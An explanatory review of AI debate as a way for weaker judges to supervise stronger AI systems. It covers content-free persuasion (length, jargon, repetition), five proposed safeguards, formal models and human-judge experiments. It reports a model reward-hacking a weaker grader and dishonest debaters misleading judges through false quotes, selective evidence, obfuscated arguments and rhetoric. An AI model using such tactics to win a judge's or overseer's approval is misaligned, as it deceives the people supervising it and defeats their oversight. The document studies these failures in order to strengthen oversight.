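# Safeguards against persuasion without information in AI debate

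## Persuasion without information, and the five rules against it

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The judge can be a person or an AI model, and usually knows less than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method. The debaters play many such games and the winner of each earns the reward, in the hope that telling the truth will be the best way to win.

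A judge in an AI debate can be swayed by a longer speech, more technical vocabulary, a surer tone, or a repeated point, even though none of these bears on which answer is correct. Researchers have tried or suggested five rules to keep them from deciding debates: using software to check quotations against the source, capping length, removing repeated claims, fixing the number of turns, and rewarding new evidence in the scoring.

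### Why use a judge who knows less

Developers train current models partly by having a person or another model score their answers, then making high-scoring answers more common. This depends on the rater being able to tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from mathematics. The researchers had a smaller model grade a more capable one, reasoning that last year's model is the natural grader for next year's. Without an opponent, the stronger model learned to win approval for wrong solutions, which researchers call reward hacking.

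Debate adds an opponent with a motive to point out flaws in an argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe. It also relies on an opponent, using a second superhuman system to scrutinise what the first proposes when people cannot check it themselves.

In the original game, both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. Then the judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to be able to assess the last unrebutted point, without comparing every destination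 in the world or knowing about the passport beforehand.

All of this depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats the claim as something to establish by experiment in each setting. Persuasion without information threatens it, because refuting a lie doesn't help if the judge picks whoever spoke longest.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opposing expert. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model only has to sound truthful and so learns only that. With human debaters, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy.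 Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges then reached 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy, and AI judges reached 76% and 54%. Both teams let the consultant write twice as much as a debater, so that the judge had about as much to read either way.

### The hidden-text test

To test whether a debate led the judge to the truth, experimenters need questions with known answers that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot. The simplest way is to give the debaters a text that the judge can't see. Michael's and Khan's teams both did this, and much of the evidence on the five rules comes from this design.

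The texts come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from English passages averaging 5,159 tokens (several thousand words). Writers who had read a whole passage wrote the questions about it, producing 6,737 four-option questions in all. One group of readers then answered with no time limit, while another had 40 seconds to skim the passage and five more to choose an answer. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong while the unhurried ones got it right, and about half of the questions meet this definition. New readers with unlimited time scored 89.1% on the hard questions.

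The debate experiments narrow this down further by using only science-fiction stories, so that a judge cannot fall back on general knowledge, and by keeping only two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had marked as the best distractor. The choice of distractor matters because a good one has some support in the story. The judge sees the speeches and the snippets the debaters choose to reveal. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, a debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of the average story.

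A known weakness of the design is that the debaters have more information than the judge but need not be any smarter. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 debaters argue before a weaker judge, Claude 2, on ordinary exam questions with nothing hidden from the judge, and the judge did no better than when it answered alone. Those models are several generations old, but a rule that works when the judge hasn't seen a text still may not work when the judge can't follow the argument.

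### What makes a statement empty

Probability theory gives a fairly exact test. Take a debater whose job is to defend answer A. The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that this debater would make it if A were correct, divided by the probability that the same debater would make it if A were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the judge should then update like this:

odds on A afterwards = odds on A before × likelihood ratio

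Either side can easily write "The story leaves no room for doubt," so that sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's view. A genuine line in which the captain admits to the sabotage is hard to find in a story where the captain is innocent, so its ratio is well above 1. Information-free persuasion is anything that shifts the verdict despite having a ratio of 1.

The ratio depends on how the debaters behave. Between ordinary people, hesitation may be a clue that someone is bluffing. But a debater rewarded for winning will learn to sound equally sure on both sides, which removes the clue. Some accidental clues remain. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they held back each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs.

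The definition of persuasion without information has to exempt reasoning as well as evidence, because an argument can inform a judge by showing what the facts imply. A perfect reasoner would not need the argument, since it adds no facts, but a real judge may not have seen the implication.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) describe several forms of persuasion without information in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text whatever its quality. Pro-jargon bias is mistaking specialist language for expertise even where it adds nothing. Anchoring is being swayed by whatever came first. The list also includes fallacies that a judge overlooks. When they rewrote one side of a debate to exploit these weaknesses, human verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

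Repetition is the easiest case to show with numbers. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, 1:1, and a debater makes a claim with a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become 2:1, a belief of 67%. The debater then repeats the claim in the second and third rounds. Since either side would repeat a helpful claim, the repeats have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge's belief should stay at 67%. A judge who counts all three statements as new evidence multiplies the odds by 2 three times and reaches 8:1, a belief of 89%.

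So far the verdict is the same, but the error matters once the other side has evidence. If the opponent produces one quotation with a ratio of 4 in favour of answer B, the correct odds on A become 2:4, or 33%, and B should win. The judge who counted three times puts the odds at 8:4, or 67%, so A wins.

People do make this mistake. *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls the failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias", and *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for it in the laboratory by asking participants to estimate a number from four equally reliable signals. One group saw the signals themselves, such as 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Another group saw the 12 and then its average with each of the others, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants in this second group could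 recover the original signals with a little arithmetic, but anyone who simply averaged the four messages would get 9.88, because all four include the 12. Most participants either corrected for the overlap completely or hardly corrected for it at all. The error almost disappeared when there were only two messages to combine, which is a modest argument for keeping debates short.

The evidence for AI judges is more mixed. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether four models would accept false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reprints, each under a different outlet's name. Phi4, also small, went from 21% to 90%. Two Gemini 2.5 models showed no significant rise, though one already accepted 93% of the claims after a single report. When all three reprints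 came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A debater repeating itself is more like the single outlet, so the figures for different outlets probably overstate the danger in a debate. But a debater who rewords a claim and attaches it to different passages can make one piece of evidence look like several.

### Falsehood and selection

Empty persuasion is one of three ways to mislead a judge, and a rule against one may not prevent the others. A debater can also say something false. This would be easy in the hidden-text test without some check on quotations. As Khan and colleagues point out, the debater with the wrong answer could then invent a story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not find out.

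A debater can also say only true things and leave out the rest. In the same study, 74% of human judges' wrong verdicts in consultancies happened because the judges could not get the key evidence from the consultant, who quoted the helpful lines and avoided the damaging ones. Barnes and colleagues found a subtler version with physics problems, where the dishonest debater broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. A selected quotation carries some information, but the judge is wrong to treat it as a typical line of the story when the debater has searched several thousand words for it. The main defence is the opponent, who can quote what is missing.

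### The five safeguards

Verified quotations mainly guard against falsehood. A debater marks a passage as a quotation, software looks for the same words in the source, and the judge sees whether they were there. The judge still has to heed the result, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when explicitly told not to. The rule helps against empty persuasion only indirectly, by making a confident assertion with no text behind it easier to spot. It does nothing against selection, since a misleading quotation passes the check as easily as a fair one.

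A word budget caps the words, characters or tokens in a speech or in the whole debate. It is meant to counter verbosity bias, and it also discourages repetition, because a debater who repeats a point has less room for anything else. Khan's team asked for 100 words and had software reject speeches outside a range of 70 to 150. Kenton and colleagues stated the limit in the prompt and deducted reward for any excess. They added the limit after the critic's speeches in early runs had grown steadily longer and the critic had begun to win almost every debate. They concede that a tight limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw. A budget cannot stop a debater from lying, and a lie may be much shorter than its refutation. It may also help a selective debater by leaving the opponent less room to supply the context.

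Removing duplicated claims would directly address the double counting in the example. Software or another model would compare each claim with the earlier ones and delete or flag the repeats. A weaker version is an instruction in the prompt. Khan's team told debaters that "there is no advantage to repeating quotes", but nothing enforced this, and repeated quotations were still a common problem in the debates that human judges got wrong. The rule doesn't address lies or selection, and it can also remove useful repetition. In a quarter of those mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence, and a reminder might have helped. A near-repeat can also add some evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to, when each is right 65%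 of the time (a likelihood ratio of about 1.9). The result is three if their errors are independent, 1.7 and 1.3 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and one if the reports are exact copies.

With a fixed turn limit, the program running the debate stops it after a set number of speeches. This keeps a debater from winning by attrition. It also limits the build-up of redundant text, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests is one reason discussion among AI judges can make their judgements less robust. Liu and colleagues used six turns, two each for openings, arguments and rebuttals, and their prompts barred new evidence from the rebuttals. Michael and colleagues set no limit but let the judge decide when to stop, with a penalty of 0.05 points for each extra round. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped too early for the debaters to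 answer the judge's final line of thought. A turn limit cannot expose lies or omissions, and a badly placed one protects them by cutting off the reply.

A scoring rubric that rewards new evidence applies most widely. The judge, or a separate scoring model, uses written criteria that give credit for each fact or inference not yet in the debate and none for length, tone or restatement. In principle, the rubric could also penalise false statements and reward a debater for supplying a line that the other side left out. An early, related example is Irving and colleagues' instruction to pick the agent who gave the most true and useful information. But whoever applies the rubric must be able to recognise new evidence, and a judge who is impressed by jargon may well mistake it for evidence. Rubrics can also serve other purposes. Liu's team adapted one from competitive debating, which an AI judge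 used to screen the debates for quality before any participant saw them. The participants did not use it to reach their verdicts.

### Four grades of evidence

Support for these rules ranges from controlled experiments to bare suggestions, and four grades are enough to keep them apart.

1. **Tested by ablation.** Experimenters removed or varied the one rule, kept everything else the same, and compared the verdicts.
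2. **Used but never varied.** The rule was in force throughout an experiment, so the result belongs to the whole package. The 84% that Michael's team reported came from debates with certified quotations, character limits and a charge for extra rounds all at once, and the figure cannot show what any one of them contributed.
3. **Measured on transcripts, not on verdicts.** Researchers counted something in the speeches, as Khan's team did when they found that weaker debaters repeated quotations more often. Such a count shows that a problem exists. It leaves open whether any judge would have decided differently without it.
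4. **Proposed only.** Someone has described the rule, and nobody has run a debate with it.

A rule can have different grades for human and AI judges. An ablation with AI judges doesn't test the rule on people, and people and AI judges are not misled by the same things. In a study by Khan and colleagues, two weaker debaters did about equally well with human judges, although AI judges had rated one far above the other.

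## What formal models say about limited and checkable arguments

Some of the support for these rules comes from mathematical models by computer scientists and economists, in which a listener must choose between two answers by relying on what better-informed speakers say. Researchers can use these models to calculate exactly how many wrong decisions a rule produces. But the modelled listener responds only to content, so we learn more from the models about how a rule affects evidence than about how it affects rhetoric.

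### Checking only the last disputed step

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve different kinds of problems. They modeled the human judge as a fast program that reads the debate and returns a verdict, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

One example is counting the primes up to some enormous number. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all. A small version shows how a debate gets round this. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob disputes this, so Alice must say how many are in each half of the range, with the two figures adding up to seven. She correctly gives four for 1–8, but her figure of three for 9–16 is one too many. Bob picks 9–16, and Alice claims one prime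 in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob picks 13–16, where only 13 is prime, and Alice claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob picks 15–16, and Alice has to commit to 15. Bob wins because the judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5.

The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Each doubling of the range adds one split, so 30 splits are enough for a billion numbers. If Alice had given the right count, she could have given true figures at every later split, and Bob would have had no false one to pick.

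The same method works on a very large class of problems. A judge without help can handle the class P, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with their size. A judge who checks a single AI's answer can also handle NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with their size, however long the computation runs. A debate with a fixed number of turns reaches only one of the levels between NP and PSPACE. Stopping the billion-number debate after ten splits, for example, would leave the judge with a disputed range of about a million numbers.

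Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a transcript the judge must inspect. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the step Bob means and three to check it. They also proved that deleting any round the judge would never look at doesn't change which side can win. This shortens the judge's reading but not the debate, because Alice still has to write out the million steps.

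The program that stands in for the judge would return the same verdict on 15 no matter how confident or long-winded Alice was. Irving and colleagues described the complexity arguments as "analogies only". They hoped that with real judges the most convincing speech would be the one that brought out a subtle point, but they also listed reasons to worry. People judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. The method also needs the judge to rule against a debater over a single exposed flaw, because that rule lets one line of argument stand in for all the others. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, Bob should lose, but a judge may still side with him because of the other point.

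### Why a claim needs evidence behind it

In the primes debate, the judge could settle the last step alone. When the judge can't see the text or experiment in dispute, much depends on whether anyone can verify what the debaters say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists studying persuasion have mostly assumed either that nobody can verify what a speaker says or that speakers can withhold evidence but not fake it.

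*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses unverifiable claims, which economists now call cheap talk. An adviser knows a number and reports on it to a listener, who acts on the report. If the two want somewhat different things, the adviser can credibly report only a range that contains the number. In the standard textbook case, the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to guess it exactly, and the adviser wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. The listener can't trust a precise report, because the adviser would inflate it. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3, and the listener then guesses 0.65 or 0.15. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 gains nothing by misreporting, because their preferred guess, 0.4, is halfway between those two. If the adviser wants the guess to be 0.25 or more too high,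 they can't credibly convey anything about the number.

A debater is a more extreme case, because a debater wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If nobody can check anything, the debaters have the same speeches available, and the same reasons for choosing them, whether A or B is correct. A is then equally likely to win in both cases, so the debate gives the judge no information about who is correct. Irving and colleagues gave a similar example: there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. They concluded that whatever the debaters reveal must be impossible to fake, and in their experiment the debaters revealed real pixels from an image.

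Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied evidence of this kind. They found that a sceptical listener can treat silence as bad news. Suppose an expert holds a test report with a score of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The expert wants the judge's estimate of the score to be as high as possible, and can show the report or keep it back. A judge who reads nothing into silence would guess the average, 2. But then experts with a 3 or a 4 would show their reports, so silence must mean a lower score, and the reasoning repeats:

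| Scores that might lie behind silence | Judge's estimate after silence | Experts who now do better by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

In what economists call unravelling, every expert with a score above 0 has a reason to speak, so the judge can infer from silence that the score is 0.

The argument depends on the judge knowing that the expert has a report. If there is only a 50% chance that the expert has one, experts with a 0 or a 1 stay silent, because the judge's best estimate after silence is about 1.6. A judge in the hidden-text test is in much the same position, not knowing whether the story contains the line that a debater has failed to quote. A word budget adds another innocent explanation for silence, because the debater may have run out of room.

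An opponent can make up for some of this. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. A sophisticated judge who knows what evidence exists and what the speakers want may not need competition. With a less sophisticated or less informed judge, competition does not always bring them all out, but it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the expert in the example faces a rival who holds the same report and wants a low estimate, even a judge who naively guesses 2 after silence ends up right. The expert will show a 3 or a 4, the rival will show a 0 or a 1, and if neither speaks the score is 2. This is a good reason to prefer debate to consultancy, provided that both sides have access to the evidence and the judge reads it correctly.

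### Two arguments out of five

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) added a limit on the number of arguments. In its model, five facts bear on a decision, each supporting either debater 1 or debater 2, and the right verdict goes to whoever has at least three. The debaters know all five facts and the listener knows none. Debaters can present only facts that support them, and they cannot lie. If one debater could present three facts, the listener would never go wrong, but the rules allow only two facts in total, to reflect how little a listener can take in. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, all weighted equally, and a listener who guessed would be wrong in about 16.

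| Procedure | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins with any two supporting facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks and must show two facts from the same group (1–3 or 4–5) | 4 |
| Both speak at once, one fact each | 5 |
| One speaks and the other replies, one fact each | 3 |

The last three rows give the lowest figures any rule can achieve with one speaker, with simultaneous speeches and with a reply, respectively. Grouping the facts helps because a speaker who has three always has two in the same group, and so never loses. A speaker with only two should lose but wins when both are in the same group, which happens in four combinations.

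To reduce the number of mistakes to three, the listener has to decide in advance which replies count against which facts. If debater 1 opens with fact 1, for instance, debater 2 wins only by replying with fact 2. Fact 3 matters just as much to the decision, but it does not count as a reply to fact 1, because the choice of reply is itself informative. An opponent who answers fact 1 with fact 3 effectively admits that fact 2 supports the other side.

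People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels is better, with an expert report for each weekday. The opponent had quoted Tuesday's report, and the student could reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply, although nothing made Wednesday more important.

The benefit of hearing a reply depends on the listener using the right rule, which is odd and unlikely to occur to most people. Glazer and Rubinstein also considered a simpler rule for a debate about five cities, two of them in the Far East. The opponent must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and a city elsewhere with another city elsewhere. This rule produced seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group produced only four, so with simple rules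 the listener did better without the opponent.

They also described a procedure that makes no mistakes and needs proof of only one fact. Debater 1 names three facts as supporting its side, without proof, and debater 2 wins by proving that one of them supports debater 2. If three facts do support debater 1, it can name those and debater 2 cannot refute the list. Otherwise, any list of three must include a false claim, which debater 2 can disprove. As in the primes debate, one side makes a complete claim, the other picks out the weak point, and the listener checks only that point. The procedure exceeds the budget by two unproven claims, which are useful because the opponent can refute them if they are false.

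*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a single speaker and a listener who can check only one claim. Suppose a request has two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and should be accepted if they add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both scores. If the listener always checks the same one and accepts a score of at least 1/2, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. Letting the speaker choose which score the listener checks is no better with that pass mark, because the speaker always picks the higher one. But if the listener then raises the pass mark to 2/3, the error rate falls to a sixth, the lowest that any rule can achieve. The higher pass mark corrects for the speaker's selection, and a judge in a debate should do the same when a debater selects a quotation.

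### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

The debaters in these models always know exactly where the opponent is wrong. That may be realistic in a dispute about a missing quotation, but much less so when one side makes a long technical argument.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this in their debates about physics. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not point out a flaw. A dishonest debater could exploit this rule with a very large argument that had a small mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater might be sure there was a mistake but be unable to find it. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

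*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are given a very large number that is the product of two large primes. Both can use a fast test to learn that it is not prime, but neither can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false for at least one range but not which. If the range he picks is divided again in the same way, for six levels in all, and one claim in ten is false at each level, he will guess right every time in about one debate in a million.

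Tight limits on speech length can make this worse. Debaters without room to write out their reasoning must summarise it in broad claims, and a broad claim can hide a mistake that the full working would expose. Barnes and colleagues limited each argument to 250 characters and found it very hard to refer precisely to an unfamiliar concept. When the honest debater attacked a claim, the dishonest one could say it had meant something else.

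Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy would not know what had happened since. Human debaters could only approximate this, for example by working in teams of two. A dishonest debater then had to settle the details in advance or risk a contradiction, which the other side could quote to the judge. The questioning made the claims more precise, and it did not use up the judge's time because it took place outside the main debate.

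*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by having one debater write out every step of its reasoning. The other debater points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater then needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under suitable conditions, the number of human judgements also stays the same however long the reasoning gets.

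In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out as badly designed. People may disagree about whether the design is bad, so Alice has to predict what share of human raters would call the study flawed, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the raters give their opinions, and Alice wins if the actual share is close enough to her prediction.

The guarantee has two main conditions. First, a person must in principle be able to check the whole written argument, which excludes problems where a checkable argument would be impossibly long. Second, small errors in human judgement must not add up to a different answer. Suppose shifting the probabilities of the individual judgements by up to 1 percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K², so the method saves effort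 only if K is small compared with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are simply wrong about some questions.

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, returns to short arguments. Alice breaks the main claim into parts, and Bob only has to estimate the probability that each part is true, not find the false one. Alice then picks a part where she claims Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part down further. At the last step, human judgement settles how far off Bob was. Under these rules, Alice's false argument no longer wins when neither debater can find the flaw. Suppose Alice makes 100 claims of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 99% chance of being true and still conclude that the argument as a whole fails. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly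 true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing.

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires more assumptions. Alice must know the right answer to every part of the argument. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of these positive studies to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, it can be certain that one of them is wrong. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol can reject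 a true claim.

Bob's protection against false arguments holds without stability, but only on average over many questions. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each breakdown, so Alice has to keep that number small. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the current paper's authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected theorem.

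Debate also relies on one of the two AIs arguing for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and use a single AI with no opponent. Their main method works for conclusions that would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements behind them were wrong. A false conclusion must then rest on many wrong judgements, and random checks can find one. If at least 5% of the judgements must be wrong, 60 random checks will miss all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time. Much of the mathematics goes into ensuring that the AI cannot change its account of those judgements once it knows which ones the judge will check. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent such changes by restoring the AI to a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In a test with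 up to 67 million automated judgements, they needed to check only about 76.

### What this means for the five rules

Of the five rules, these models support only verified quotations when the judge is perfectly rational. Such a judge would discount tone and repetition without a rule, but could not recover evidence that nobody can verify.

A word budget can only hurt a perfectly rational judge, who could skip the padding anyway and would lose any evidence that didn't fit. Glazer and Rubinstein took the limit as given and asked how best to work within it, so they did not show that imposing one improves decisions. Later work on debate suggests limiting what the judge reads rather than what the debaters write, and letting the opponent choose the part the judge checks.

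Removing exact repeats would make no difference to a rational judge, who has already read the claim. The proof that deleting rounds is safe covers only rounds the judge never looks at, so it doesn't apply to repeats, which the judge does read.

Theory gives reasons both for and against limiting the number of turns. More turns let a debate narrow down harder problems, but they can also give a fallible judge more chances to make mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a human judge who sometimes errs when checking an AI's claims. In their model, each extra check helps catch false claims but also makes the judge more likely to reject a true one. If the judge carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim passes ten checks only about 60% of the time. A false claim with a 50% chance of passing each check passes all ten about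 once in a thousand attempts. The best number of checks therefore depends on how reliable the judge is.

Of the safeguards, scoring rubrics get the least support from formal models. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, when debaters present one fact each, a rubric that gave one point for each new fact would declare a tie in 30 of the 32 cases. The listener does better by considering which fact each reply answers, which a simple rubric would not account for.

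The case for budgets, removing repeats or rubrics depends largely on real judges being open to empty persuasion, which these models leave out. Irving and colleagues' judge is a program, and Glazer and Rubinstein's listener follows a rule fixed in advance. In the later debate models, human judgements define what counts as correct, so a judge swayed by a confident tone would not count as mistaken. Zhang and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem. Their model requires the chance of passing a false claim to stay below a known limit whatever the AI writes, and they point out that an AI could exploit AI judges' preference for longer answers. No theorem can establish that a particular human or AI judge stays below that limit, so researchers have to test it, for instance by adding empty persuasion to a debate and seeing whether the verdict changes.

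## Experiments that add empty persuasion to a debate

Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on human judges, using four short detective stories from a mystery website. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the site's readers had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One side accuses Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide it. The judge had not read the story, and both debaters drew on the same list of sentences from it.

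Over six turns, both sides described the case, made their accusations and replied to each other. The researchers generated one plain debate for each story and then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
- **Jargon:** the debater restates ordinary facts in legal or technical terms, such as "a localized temporal inconsistency" for a mismatch in times.
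- **Fallacy:** the debater builds the case on one of seven reasoning errors, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- **Verbosity:** the debater argues at greater length and adds a supporting reason.

The researchers applied every style to each side in two versions, which gave 64 altered debates in addition to four plain ones. Each participant judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the right side. The researchers excluded 31 people who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369 for the analysis.

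When the first speaker used one of the four styles, 66.9% of participants sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards the side using the rhetoric was half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Style | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
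| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Only 72 to 76 people saw each style, so none of the four estimates is statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that these styles as a group sway people, but it provides little evidence about which of them a safeguard should target.

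In the plain debates, 70.8% of participants sided with the first speaker. That share was slightly lower when the first speaker used rhetoric and about 21 points lower when the second speaker did. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, so the difference between the two speakers may be due to chance, but the 8.6 points don't measure how much a debater gains by using rhetoric instead of speaking plainly. The interval also reflects variation between participants, not between stories, and four stories are too few to tell how much the effect varies between them.

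### The rules already in force

Liu's debates already followed some of the rules meant to prevent persuasion without information. Debaters took fixed turns, could not introduce new evidence in rebuttals, and could interpret the facts but not invent any. The debates were also screened for quality. The shift appeared anyway. It might have been larger without these rules, but the researchers never ran the debates that way.

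Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches exactly as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent answered the plain version of the case and could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. The argument for using debate depends on opponents pointing out such flaws. The researchers conclude that rhetoric can sway judges even when the other side can respond, but they show this only for an opponent who does not respond to the rhetoric itself.

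The researchers also selected the altered debates for their effect. Six AI models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. In the plain version of a debate about a stolen trophy, five of the six models picked the thief. In one version where the innocent suspect's accuser used jargon, none did. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical wordy or jargon-filled speech would probably do less. But a debater that drafts several speeches and submits the most persuasive one would make much the same selection.

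The verbose version also added some information, since it gave a second reason with its own facts and an explanation of why they mattered. A sensible judge might give that reason some weight. Jargon is the clearest case of empty persuasion, because the debater presents the same facts in different words.

Liu's team told the AI debaters which style to use, so the experiment can show that judges are susceptible to these styles, but not how often a debater trained to win would use them or whether it would find something more effective.

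### Could judges simply watch out for rhetoric?

After giving a verdict, participants answered questions about bias in how each side had argued. They were not good at spotting it. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the side with the rhetoric, and 11% named the style.

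People who correctly identified the side using the added rhetoric had voted for it less often, 48% of the time compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the rhetoric may have helped them resist it. But they answered the questions after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it.

They were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% correct against 51%. This is not so surprising, because the rhetoric was on the true side in half of the altered debates. A judge who marks a side down for its style will sometimes reject a correct answer that a debater has argued badly. Experience with debating or judging debates did not reliably help, and neither did familiarity with the style. Participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

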